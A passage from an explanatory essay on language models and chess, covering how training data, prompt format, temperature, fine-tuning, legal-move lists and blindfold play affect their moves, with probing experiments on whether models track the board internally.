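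Dynomight noticed that the open models played much worse when the prompt ended with a space after the move number. Carlini explains that this is likely because a model's vocabulary attaches spaces to the beginnings of words, so a prompt ending in a space produces a sequence that is rare in normal text. Move numbering may also make a prompt unfamiliar. Burns and colleagues print example prompts that they say follow OpenAI's pretraining format, and these number Black's moves separately, as in "1. d4 1... Nf6". If the pretraining games all looked like this, even an ordinary PGN is slightly unfamiliar to GPT-4.

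Data and format together seem to explain most of the gap. Other companies' completion models were weak even when given a plain game record to continue, which suggests the data matters. Among OpenAI's models, the format strongly affected how much skill they showed. Chat training probably matters mainly because it introduces the conversational format, since GPT-4o could still play after chat training. Chat training may also destroy some skill, but testing that would require a completion version of GPT-4o, and by then gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was the only completion model OpenAI still offered.

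### Predicting the player

A model trained on human game records predicts what a person would play, which often isn't the best move. Carlini demonstrated this with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king out on the second move. People who play the Bongcloud usually aren't being serious, and their opponents often copy them by moving their own king out. The model made the same reply, which is one of the worst available, instead of a sensible one such as developing its pieces normally.

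Carlini then took puzzle positions and replaced the moves that had led to them. A program found other legal sequences that ended in the same position but made no sense as chess, with players giving away queens. The model solved only half as many puzzles with these histories. An engine that receives just the board would have played the same in both cases.

Carlini offers two explanations for the model's failures after a sequence of absurd moves. The moves may resemble those of weak players, so the model predicts a weak player's next move. Or the strange sequence may disrupt the model's internal representation of the board. The first should lead to legal but bad moves, and the second to more illegal ones. Carlini's scoring counts wrong and illegal moves equally as failures, so it can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

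Imitation might seem to limit a model to the strength of the people it learned from. Zhang and colleagues worked out when this is true. If k players contribute equally to the data, a model that learns it perfectly gives each move y in a position x the players' average probability:

```
f(y | x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y | x) + f₂(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)]
```

Picking moves with these probabilities is like letting a randomly chosen player make each move. The expected result is the average of the players' results, so it can't be better than the best player's.

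Changing how the model picks its move can avoid this problem. Temperature, written τ, controls how much chance enters the choice. In the form most language models use, a move with probability p gets a new weight of p^(1/τ), and the weights are then rescaled to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. Near zero, the model almost always plays the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players whose games it learned from.

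A vote helps only if people make different mistakes. If 40% of players find the right move in a position and the others split evenly among six bad ones, the right move wins the vote, but it loses if the other 60% all fall for the same trap.

| Temperature | Right move, mistakes scattered | Right move, mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |

When a model trained on human games chooses its moves, lowering the temperature removes mistakes that vary from player to player but makes the mistakes most players share more frequent. The model can therefore become stronger overall while getting worse in positions that fool most people, which is one way human games could give it a blind spot.

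Zhang and colleagues trained networks of 50 million parameters on Lichess games in PGN, leaving out all players rated above a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings, and they lost a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. They did not reach this level at a temperature of 1.

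Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the network with the 1000 limit, lowering the temperature raised the expected chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder, and that different players blunder in different positions.

The network with the 1500 limit didn't play better than the players in its data. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the data lacked variety. In their view, a player rated 1000 may play roughly like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but the same isn't true of 1500 and 2000 players. They found that players' choices varied less in the data with the higher limit, which supports this explanation. But it's still tentative, because they could measure the variation only in positions with more than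 100 recorded moves, which leaves out most of the middlegame. They also stress that averaging removes errors and gives no evidence that a model can find ideas that its human sources didn't have.

gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct shows no sign of playing better than the people whose games it learned from. If it learned from the same filtered games as GPT-4, its estimated ratings of 1643 to 1800 put it at or below the weakest players in the collection, although the rating scales may differ. Filtering out weaker players removes many bad moves, but it also removes the strange positions that those moves create, so a model can't learn from how people play them.

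### What more chess training adds

Fine-tuning can make a language model much better at chess than pretraining alone. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model sees a position and learns to copy a given answer. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) used it to build ChessLLM, which reached a rating of 1788 in games against Stockfish. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* that ChessLLM learned from 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of complete games.

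In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own answers and a program scores them. Liu and colleagues used both methods to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model first learned from conversations about chess, then from selected games that other language models had played in ChessArena. In the last stage, Stockfish scored its moves.

| Measure | Original model | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
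|---|---|---|---|
| ChessArena rating, list of legal moves supplied | 1335 | 1612 | 1776 |
| Chose one of Stockfish's top three moves, list supplied | 13.4% | 23.4% | 40.2% |
| Chose a legal move, no list | 9.8% | 66.3% | 87.6% |
| Chose one of the top three moves, no list | 2.1% | 13.3% | 20.2% |

These ratings are on ChessArena's own scale, where a random player is rated 1524 and Maia-1100 is rated 2220. The original model was therefore worse than random play, and the trained model was still far behind Maia-1100. The trained model solved 10.5% of a set of puzzles, while Maia-1100 solved 74.6%. It finds good moves only half as often without the list, so Liu and colleagues suspect that it still depends partly on memorisation.

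Training on easy problems doesn't necessarily help with hard ones. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on chess puzzles rated below various limits, the lowest being 800. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

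Hwang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved their models' chess only up to a point. They trained three small Qwen and Llama models on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles, giving each model the FEN and a list of legal moves. The training method has a model answer the same position several times and reinforces the answers that score better than the rest. If only the best move earns a reward, a weak model often gets every attempt wrong, leaving nothing to reinforce. A model with a 2% chance of finding the best move on each attempt has about an 85% chance of missing it eight times in a row.

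Hwang and colleagues therefore also tried a graded reward, using a chess network that estimates the chance of winning after each move. This generally worked better, but every model levelled off at about 25–30% of puzzles solved. The network supplying the rewards solved 95.4%, so the models still had more to learn from it. First training the models on 1,000 examples of o3's reasoning made their explanations more thorough but didn't raise the maximum share of puzzles they solved.

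Hwang and colleagues attribute the limit on the models' performance to how little chess they learned in pretraining. Before further training, none of the models could give the correct FEN, a text record of the position, after being shown a position and one to five moves. The chat versions chose the better of two moves only 52–54% of the time, barely above chance. The FEN test is harsh, since one wrong character fails the whole answer, but the results are still very poor. The argument's weak point is that Hwang and colleagues never trained a model with more chess in its pretraining to see whether that limit would rise.

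Dionisopoulos and colleagues came closer to that test. They trained a Qwen model of the same generation and size as one of Hwang's on 120 million tokens, mostly chess-related, before applying reinforcement learning. The resulting model beat gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open reasoning model, on several chess tests. The scores aren't comparable with Hwang's because the tests differ, but a lack of chess knowledge does seem to have limited Hwang's models.

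Bare best moves and short sequences of best moves worked much better as training data than written explanations of an engine's search, which made the model worse when used as the main chess data. Most of the text in the explanations was stock phrasing, and after some training a small test model could predict 71% of it with near certainty. Only 24–29% of the move text became that predictable. Game records have the same advantage because they consist almost entirely of moves.

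Learning only the best move often led the model, after reinforcement learning, to write reasoning that didn't match the move it then played, even though its moves had improved. Models that learned sequences of moves mostly kept their reasoning and moves consistent.

In full games, the best model from this work still did badly against o3. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suspect this is because their training data concentrated on middlegames and endgames, leaving the model weak in the opening. Pretraining on whole game records avoids that gap, since every record starts with the opening.

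## Why do language models make illegal moves?

A language model's move can be counted as illegal because the model misread the board, read the board correctly but misapplied a rule, or wrote a legal move in a form the program can't use. Most published figures combine failures from at least two of these causes, so a high rate of failed moves isn't enough to show that the model misread the board.

### What goes wrong

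The simplest error is trying to move a piece from a square where the model has none. Kolasani and colleagues give an example in which a model playing Black tried to move from b6 to c5. The piece on b6 was a white knight, and knights can't move one square diagonally.

Sometimes the piece exists but another piece blocks its path. Liu and colleagues reproduce a written analysis by Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, of a position early in a Sicilian Defence. The analysis correctly puts Black's queen on d8 and a black pawn on d6. It then follows a knight capture on d4 with "Qxd4", although the queen would have to pass through the d6 pawn to get there. The model wrote this move only in its analysis and didn't play it, but an illegal move on the board can arise in the same way.

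A move is also illegal if it leaves the mover's own king in check. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues named this as a common reason for retries in Game Arena. Such a move may follow the piece's own movement rules, so a model also has to consider the opponent's lines of attack.

Castling and en passant depend on earlier moves, and a picture of the board doesn't show whether they are still allowed. The board drawing in *LLM CHESS* omits this information. A FEN includes it, but a model can still overlook the relevant letters. Neither *LLM CHESS* nor Liu and colleagues' *ChessArena* counts illegal castling and en passant attempts separately.

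Another rejected move from *LLM CHESS* is harder to classify. Black, whose pieces are the small letters, asked to move from d5 to e4 here:

```
8  . k . . . b . .
7  . p . . p p . r
6  p . . . . . . .
5  . . . p . . . .
4  . . . r . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  P K b . . . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

The rejected move, d5 to e4, is consistent with three different errors. The piece on d5 is a pawn, and pawns move diagonally only to capture. The model may have failed to apply that rule, or it may have wrongly placed a white piece on e4. It may also have selected the rook's legal move from d4 to e4 and written the wrong row.

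Finally, a model may fail to give a usable move at all. In one *LLM CHESS* experiment, o4-mini was supposed to choose an action after reading other models' suggestions but commented on the quality of the suggestions instead.

### Protocol errors in *LLM CHESS*

*LLM CHESS* tests whether models can finish a game. According to its website, LLM Chess, the project began in a programming class in which two models played each other. No game finished with the prompts from the class. Kolasani and colleagues therefore started with a very weak opponent, a program that picks legal moves at random. Each model played 30 games as Black, limited to 100 moves per side.

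| How games ended | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Model lost through a protocol error | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Model won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Model lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |

A protocol error here means going over the limit on failed attempts or conversational turns. The random player almost never won by checkmate, so nearly all the losses came from protocol errors.

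These averages leave out 35 models that lost every game through protocol errors. Including them would raise the share of games lost this way from about 56% to about 75%.

Across 76 models, Kolasani and colleagues counted about 75 illegal moves per 1,000 moves, compared with about 123 unusable replies. The unusable replies were typically long answers from which the program couldn't extract an action. The rate of illegal moves was still high for models that could request a list of legal moves, and some chose a move that wasn't on the list they had just received.

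Difficulty following the protocol can make a model score well below its chess ability. In another experiment, Kolasani and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 Mini suggest actions, while a GPT-4.1 model wrote the final answer. On its own, DeepSeek-R1 scored 32.3% against the random player and completed 62.4% of its games without interruption. The group scored 62.9% and completed every game without interruption. A similar group built around Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the score from 41.9% to 78.9%. The GPT-4.1 models were weaker chess players than their partners but better at following instructions.

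Kolasani and colleagues also varied the set-up for two reasoning models run at low effort. A score of 100 means the model won every game, and a draw counts as half a win.

| Set-up | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: model asks for board and legal moves | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Both always in the prompt | 71.7 | 96.7 |
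| Board as a FEN instead of a drawing | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Board as a FEN, no list of legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Standard, with earlier moves added | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| Both in the prompt, with earlier moves added | 66.7 | 95.0 |

Each result comes from 30 games, so a ten-point difference could easily be chance. The larger differences are more informative. o4-mini gained over 20 points when it was automatically given the information it previously had to request. Replacing the board diagram with FEN notation helped o4-mini almost as much but made no difference for Grok 3 Mini.

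Compared with the other games that used a FEN, o4-mini lost about 8 points when the list was removed and Grok 3 Mini lost about 27. Only the second drop is large enough to take seriously. The main text of *LLM CHESS* reports that o4-mini did better without the list, but it compares those games with the standard set-up, which uses a drawing of the board. The games without the list used a FEN because the drawing doesn't show castling rights, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the list.

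Adding the earlier moves had little effect on o4-mini's score but cut its blunders from 11.2% of moves to 1.6%. A random opponent rarely punishes a blunder, so a big improvement in play can leave the score almost unchanged.

### What a list of legal moves does

*ChessArena* has models play each other and gives them the position in FEN with the last ten moves. A model has five retries after a failed attempt. There are four modes: Bullet forbids written reasoning, Blitz permits it, Standard is for reasoning models, and Blindfold replaces the FEN with the moves of the game. In each mode, Liu and colleagues can include a list of legal moves.

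They tested the effect of the list on 1,000 positions from these games. The "top three" columns give the share of all answers that matched one of Stockfish's three best moves.

| Model | Legal, with list | Legal, without | Top three, with list | Top three, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% | 25.9% | 29.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6% | 68.4% | 26.1% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 82.5% | 32.7% | 23.7% |
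| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% | 37.6% | 40.5% |
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 58.7% | 62.0% |

GPT-4.1's legal-move rate rises from about 70% to about 98% when the prompt lists the legal moves. Changing the move history had a smaller effect. Without the list, Liu and colleagues measured a rate of 68.4% with no earlier moves, 70.2% with the moves in UCI notation and 75.4% with the moves in PGN. They suggest that PGN helps because the model saw more of it in training.

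Giving a model the list of legal moves does not reliably lead to better moves. GPT-4.1 found a top move slightly more often without the list, even though more than a quarter of its answers were then illegal. Among its legal answers, 41% were top-three moves without the list and 27% with it. Part of this gap must come from selection, since the positions where GPT-4.1 finds a legal move unaided are probably easier. But selection can't explain why GPT-4.1 solved 15.9% of the puzzles without the list and 7.2% with it, because illegal moves counted as failures there.

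Liu and colleagues found that models without a reasoning mode often answered at once when they had a list, and worked through the position when they didn't. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did better with the list, so this can't be true of every model.

In full games, the list prevents many forfeits. GPT-4.1 forfeited 34 of the 38 Blitz games it lost without the list, compared with 12 of the 44 it lost with it.

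Formatting was a separate problem in *ChessArena* too, and it affected some of the strongest models most. Without the list of legal moves, o3 gave an unreadable answer in 51.1% of its attempts and an illegal move in only 1.6%. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 1.4% and 40.8%. Counting every failed attempt as a failure to understand the board would rank o3 below DeepSeek-V3, even though o3 is the stronger player.

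### Long games or complicated positions?

One might expect a model to get more confused as a game goes on. In *ChessArena*, illegal moves became rarer:

| Stage or type of position | Illegal attempts |
|---|---|
| Moves 0–40 | 5.38% |
| Moves 40–80 | 3.18% |
| Moves 80–120 | 1.90% |
| Moves 120–160 | 1.41% |
| After move 160 | 1.79% |
| 24 or more pieces | 5.48% |
| 12 to 24 pieces | 3.09% |
| Fewer than 12 pieces | 1.60% |
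| 30 or more legal moves | 4.83% |
| 20 to 30 legal moves | 2.75% |
| 10 to 20 legal moves | 2.09% |
| Fewer than 10 legal moves | 2.73% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that endgames are easier for language models because they are simpler. This makes sense when the model receives a new FEN before each move, because it doesn't have to remember earlier moves. A full board has more pieces to read and more lines that can be blocked.

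Models make illegal moves more often in positions with many legal moves, which is some evidence that they aren't guessing. Guesses would be illegal less often in those positions, because more of the possible moves are legal. The small rise in illegal moves when there are fewer than ten legal moves may come from positions in which the king is in check, where most of the usual moves are illegal.

However, these figures pool all the models, and the worst models' games end early. DeepSeek-V3 without the list forfeited every game it lost, after 11 moves on average. Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, a small model for programming, lost 31 games, 28 of them by forfeit, after an average of 4 moves. Such models contribute many illegal moves to the first row of the table and almost none to the later rows, so the rate of illegal moves would fall with move number even if no model improved during a game.

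Comparing moves within the same game avoids this problem. In Game Arena, this comparison gave the opposite result, with retries coming mainly later in the game, after a familiar Sicilian opening. The first 40 moves in *ChessArena* extend well past the opening, so both results could be true if models make the fewest illegal moves in familiar openings, the most in crowded middlegames, and somewhat fewer in simple endgames. Testing this would require a single model's illegal-move rate at each stage of the game.

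Conversation length matters more when the model has to work out the position from the moves. In Blindfold mode without the list, DeepSeek-R1 made its illegal moves after an average of 112 conversational turns and its legal moves after an average of 72. For o3, the averages were 129 and 88.

### How often does it still happen?

According to chessbenchllm figures for November 2026, the leading models from Google and OpenAI now make legal moves more than 99% of the time when they are shown the board, even without a list of legal moves.

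Small differences per move add up over a game. If p is the chance that a move is legal at the first attempt, and each move is independent of the others, the chance of at least one illegal attempt in 40 moves is

```
1 − p^40
```

The last column below gives the chance of two or more, which matters because under chessbenchllm's rules a second illegal move forfeits the game.

| Model | Legal per move | At least one illegal attempt | Two or more |
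|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 99.8% | 8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 99.5% | 18% | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 98.2% | 52% | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 (no thinking) | 93.1% | 94% | 77% |

Real errors probably cluster, which would put the illegal attempts into fewer games but make them more likely to end in a forfeit.

The top figures are also less certain than they look. Gemini 4 Carbon's 99.8% comes from 13 games, or about 500 moves if the games were of ordinary length. At that length, it made roughly one illegal move, and two more would have lowered its score to match GPT-6 Astra's.

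Written reasoning prevents most illegal moves. GPT-5.2 made illegal moves 2.5% of the time with thinking turned off and 0.3% at high effort, with more than 60 games in each condition.

Models have improved a lot since 2024. Kagi's *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) gave each model 1,000 positions as FENs and asked for the best move. GPT-4o gave an illegal move 12.7% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 46.4% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 68.3%. These rates may be somewhat too high, because the example prompt asks for White's best move in a position where the FEN has Black to move. If the other prompts had the same error, a model could answer the question as asked and still give an illegal move.

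### The coherence score

According to *ChessBench*, the formula for chessbench.ai's coherence score is

```
coherence = share of moves that are legal × share of games with no illegal move
```

Neither share can be greater than 1, so the share of games without an illegal move is at least as high as the coherence score. GPT-5.4 has the highest score, 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. If at least 99% of its moves were legal, between 7.6% and 8.5% of its games contained one.

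If errors are independent and a game has 40 moves, as assumed earlier, coherence equals p^41, where p is the legal-move rate. Small differences in p therefore appear as large differences in coherence, and one can calculate p from coherence.

| Model | Coherence, July 2026 | Implied legal-move rate | Rate on chessbenchllm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 | 99.8% | 99.7% (high) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 99.7% | 96.8–98.0% (with thinking) |
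| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.810 | 99.5% | 99.5% (medium), 99.7% (high) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.764 | 99.3% | not listed |
| o3 | 0.716 | 99.2% | 99.2% |

A fall from 0.915 to 0.716 may mean only that a model makes eight illegal moves in 1,000 instead of two. For three of the four models that appear on both sites, the implied rates are within a fraction of a point of chessbenchllm's. GPT-5.5 is the exception, and the two sites' estimates of playing strength also differ most for that model.

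The scores can't distinguish between the possible causes of an illegal move, and they are compatible with legal-move rates above 99%.

### Does an illegal move prove that the board was lost?

The *ChessBench* essay argues that a model making an illegal move "has, at that moment, lost track of what the board actually looks like". Its main evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its legal-move rate on chessbench.ai from 8% to 73%. The essay calls this the decisive test of its claim, but concedes that the model might instead have trouble working out which moves are legal.

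The concession is right, and it applies equally to GPT-4.1's rise from about 70% to about 98%. A list of legal moves helps a model that has misread the board just as much as one that has read it correctly but forgotten a pin, so we would expect an improvement in either case.

Even with the list of legal moves, Claude Opus failed 27% of the time. It only had to copy a move from the list, which requires no knowledge of the board, so these failures suggest trouble with the instructions or the format. The same trouble could account for some of the failures without the list.

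The models that failed Kagi's test either misread the FEN or misapplied the rules. They could not have lost track of the game, because each model saw only a single position.

Liu and colleagues tried to test reading the board separately from applying the rules. In 200 positions, they named a square and asked which piece stood on it and what legal moves that piece had.

| Model | Piece named correctly | Share of listed moves that were legal | Share of legal moves that it listed |
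|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 89.3% | 92.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.0% | 87.6% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.0% | 81.8% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 80.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |

GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 nearly always identified a piece correctly but were much less reliable about where it could move. They may have misapplied the rules, but they may also have misread other squares on the board. To list a rook's moves, a model has to read the rook's square and every square along its rank and file. If it reads each square correctly 98% of the time and five squares matter, it gets them all right only about 90% of the time. Misreading alone could therefore produce a gap like GPT-4.1's.

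The models' written analyses are better evidence, because a reader can check the next imagined move against the stated board. In the Sicilian position, Qwen3-235B-A22B had the queen and the pawn on the right squares but still moved one through the other. *ChessArena* contains a clearer case, from the small Qwen model that Liu and colleagues trained on chess. Its analysis correctly puts a black knight on g6 and a black rook on f6. It then has White's queen take the rook and Black's knight recapture, but the knight would have to move one square sideways, which is illegal wherever the other pieces are.

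Some illegal moves come from misapplying the rules to a board the model has just described correctly. These two cases don't show how common this is, and neither model is among the strongest of 2026. A defender of the essay's claim could reply that a model may write "knight on g6" and still not use that fact a few lines later.

A direct test would have the model write out the full board before each move. The tester could then check every rejected move against that board. If the move is legal there, the model probably misread the position, and if it is illegal there too, the error was in applying the rules or writing down the move.

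## Does the model keep track of where the pieces are?

A language model might represent the position accurately in its internal activity and still be unable to write it down or choose moves that fit it. Researchers have therefore tested whether they can read the position from a model's internal activity, and whether the model can state the position and use it. They can read it very accurately from small networks trained only on chess. General language models from 2025 did badly when they had to work out the position from a long list of moves, and much better when they were shown the board.

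### Unfinished moves as questions

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues tested board tracking without looking inside the network. They used the design of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and trained networks from scratch on up to 200,000 games in UCI notation. The networks never saw a board or the rules.

UCI notation gives the start square first, so an unfinished move works as a question:

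```
e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1
```

The network now has to predict where the piece on f1 goes. That piece is a bishop, so b5 would be a legal answer. An answer of g1 would suggest that the network is tracking the wrong piece on f1, since a bishop can't move sideways. An answer of g2 would suggest that it has lost track of the white pawn there.

Toshniwal and colleagues added piece letters to a random share of the training moves so that they could also ask the networks where a piece is now. After the game above, a network given the letter "N" should name the square of a white knight, and either f3 or b1 is correct. They tested the networks 51 to 100 half-moves into games that were not in the training data.

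| Question | 15,000 training games | 200,000 training games |
|---|---|---|
| Where is a piece of the type that moved next? | 91.3% | 100.0% |
| Where is some other movable piece? | 89.3% | 99.6% |
| Name a legal destination for the piece that moved next | 74.0% | 97.7% |
| Name a legal destination for some other piece | 65.5% | 91.9% |

When trained on enough games, the network almost always located the pieces correctly. It was less reliable at identifying where they could move, especially when asked about a piece the player had not chosen to move. Toshniwal and colleagues explain that such a piece has legal moves but often no sensible ones, and that the training games contain few senseless moves to learn from. In *ChessArena*, GPT-4.1 also named pieces more reliably than it listed their moves.

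The networks also depended on the earlier moves. Toshniwal and colleagues limited a network's attention to the latest 50 tokens, about 25 half-moves, and measured how often it predicted a legal destination for the piece that moved next. The rate fell from 92.9% to 86.0% with 50,000 training games, but only from 97.7% to 95.8% with 200,000. Unlike a blindfold player, who can remember the current position and forget how it arose, these networks have no single stored board to update. They work out the position from the game record each time, with the help of intermediate results from earlier moves.

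### Reading the board with a linear probe

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Researchers use a linear probe, which is a simple formula, to try to recover a fact from the numbers at one layer. They train the probe separately and leave the model unchanged.

Suppose a layer produces 512 numbers, a₁ to a₅₁₂, and the question is whether a black rook stands on a8. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

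```
score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅₁₂a₅₁₂
```

The probe learns its weights from positions where the contents of each square are known. For each of the 64 squares, it calculates thirteen scores, one for empty and one for each of the twelve kinds of piece, and picks the highest.

The formula is deliberately simple, because a more powerful program might recover the board by replaying the game from traces of the moves, and its success would reveal little about the network. A weighted sum can't replay a game, so if it recovers the board, the network must already have done most of the computation needed to locate the pieces.

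*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) applied this method to two small networks, with 25 million and 50 million parameters. They learned from 16 million Lichess games in PGN, one character at a time. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest level of Stockfish 16, which Karvonen estimates at about 1300 Elo. In a sample of 100 of its games, none matched a training game after ten moves by each side, so it wasn't reciting games.

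Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, all new to the networks.

| Network | Squares read correctly |
|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained on chess | 99.6% |
| 8 layers, trained on chess | 99.1% |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7% |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0% |

The comparison with untrained networks is necessary because much of a chessboard is easy to guess. Many squares are usually empty, and some pieces rarely leave their starting squares. A probe can get three-quarters of the squares right with almost no information from the network.

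The 99.6% is also a figure for single squares, and amounts to about one wrong square in every four boards. If the errors were independent, the probe would get all 64 squares right on about 77% of boards (0.996^64). The real share is probably higher because a misplaced piece makes two squares wrong, so errors tend to come in pairs.

### Editing the board inside the network

A successful probe shows that the network contains information about where the pieces are, but the network might not use it. Karvonen tested this by changing the network's internal representation of the board and checking whether its moves changed to match.

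If the network's next move was to push a pawn from c2 to c3, for example, Karvonen removed that pawn from the internal board by subtracting the probe's pattern for "my pawn on c2" from the network's activations at several layers. The unchanged game text still implied a pawn on c2. Karvonen then sampled five new moves from the network and repeated the procedure in 5,000 positions.

| Larger network | Moves legal on the real board | Moves legal with the piece removed |
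|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Internal board edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

Without the edit, most of the network's moves were illegal on the altered board, usually because it tried to move the missing piece. The edit raised the share of legal moves to 92%.

The edit seems to have done more than stop the network from moving that piece. After the edit, 14.6% of moves were illegal on the real board and only 8.0% on the altered one, so at least 6.6% were legal only on the altered board. Karvonen explains that the network had started moving other pieces onto occupied squares, such as a queen from d3 to c2. It was treating the square as empty, which is strong evidence that the internal board affects its choice of move.

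The edit also made the record of the other pawns less distinct. Its success depended heavily on which layer was edited. In the smaller network, editing only the fifth of the eight layers made 85.5% of moves legal on the altered board. Editing only the last layer gave 42.5%, barely more than the 41.0% with no edit. The network has apparently finished using its record of the board by the last layer.

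These results come from small networks trained only on chess. The same test requires access to a model's internal numbers, so nobody outside OpenAI or Google can run it on GPT or Gemini. Outside researchers have to judge those models by what they write.

### Blindfold games

A completion model that continues a PGN plays much like a blindfold chess player, who hears the moves but doesn't see the board. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played this way for thousands of moves without making an illegal one. Chat and reasoning models have done worse when playing from a conversation.

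In the Blindfold mode of *ChessArena*, the model receives each of its opponent's moves as a message and has to work out the position itself. Liu and colleagues picked 100 positions from these conversations and had two reasoning models write out the board as a FEN. DeepSeek-R1 was right 5% of the time and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking 1%. Both models named the piece on a given square correctly every time when given the board, but they couldn't reliably work out the position from a long game.

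The two scores may understate how well the models tracked the pieces. A FEN ends with the move number, which was wrong in many answers. If the scoring covered the whole string, an answer could fail even with every piece in the right place.

Small errors also add up over a long game. These positions came from a set of conversations that averaged 47 exchanges, or about 94 half-moves. A model that handled each half-move correctly 97% of the time and never recovered from a mistake would finish with a fully correct board in 6% of games. At 99.9% per half-move, it would do so in 91%. The scores of 5% and 1% therefore can't be compared with Karvonen's 99.6%, which measures accuracy on single squares.

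Liu and colleagues also compared the models' moves in the same positions with and without the board provided. None of these models received a list of legal moves, and "top three" again means Stockfish's three best moves.

| Model | Legal, board shown | Legal, blindfold | Top three, board shown | Top three, blindfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 86.9% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 21.5% |
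| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7% | 43.6% | 36.0% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 44.6% | 23.7% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 72.7% | 29.3% | 20.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 77.3% | 18.2% | 18.9% |

The four reasoning models at the top made far more illegal moves without the board. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answered without a long chain of thought, made no more than they did with it. These two are unlikely to be better than o3 at remembering a position, and their answers suggest a different explanation.

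Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3 often moved the same piece they had moved on their previous turn. In one example, after more than 80 turns of conversation, GPT-4.1 had just moved a piece from f1 to h3 and then moved it from h3 to e6. This trick produces many legal moves because the piece is certainly on that square unless the opponent has just captured it. It works equally well at any stage of a game. GPT-4.1's legal and illegal moves both came after 94 turns on average, while DeepSeek-R1 and o3 made their illegal moves much later in the game than their legal ones. But a model using the trick ignores almost everything else on the board, and GPT-4.1 found a top-three move less often when playing blindfold.

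Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking tried to replay the game. It identified its side as White and began to trace its knight's moves from g1. After a few steps it got stuck repeating that the knight went from f7 to h8 and back.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reconstructed part of the position: a bishop on h3, a "rook/queen" on e7 and the black king on a6. It assumed that Black had little else left. It then moved the piece on e7 to a7, reasoning that no known black piece was in the way.

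o3 coped best. It won all 16 of its blindfold games without a list of legal moves, although 15 of those wins came from forfeits by its opponents.

### Questions about a visible board

Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, tested 15 general language models on 3,500 questions, nearly all of them about a position given as a FEN. The questions fall into five categories:

- *Structural* questions cover the basics, such as listing the pieces, finding the legal moves, or giving the new FEN after up to 15 half-moves.
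- *Motifs* questions ask for patterns such as pins and forks.
- *Short Tactics* questions ask for the best move in a puzzle.
- *Position Judgment* questions ask which of five values is closest to Stockfish's evaluation.
- *Semantic* questions ask which of four written comments fits the position and the move just played.

GPT-5 with thinking turned on had the highest overall score, 79.3%. It answered 97% of the Structural questions correctly but only 40% of the Position Judgment questions, where guessing would give 20%. With thinking turned off, it scored 44.0% overall. Short Tactics was the hardest category across all models, with an average score of 17.4%.

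GPT-5's Structural score is impressive because answers had to match exactly, so a single missing legal move counted as a failure. Of the 1,100 questions in this category, 300 asked for an updated FEN. Even if all of GPT-5's errors were on those questions, it got at least 87% of them right. It could therefore update a board over a short sequence of moves, a much easier task than rebuilding one after 94 half-moves.

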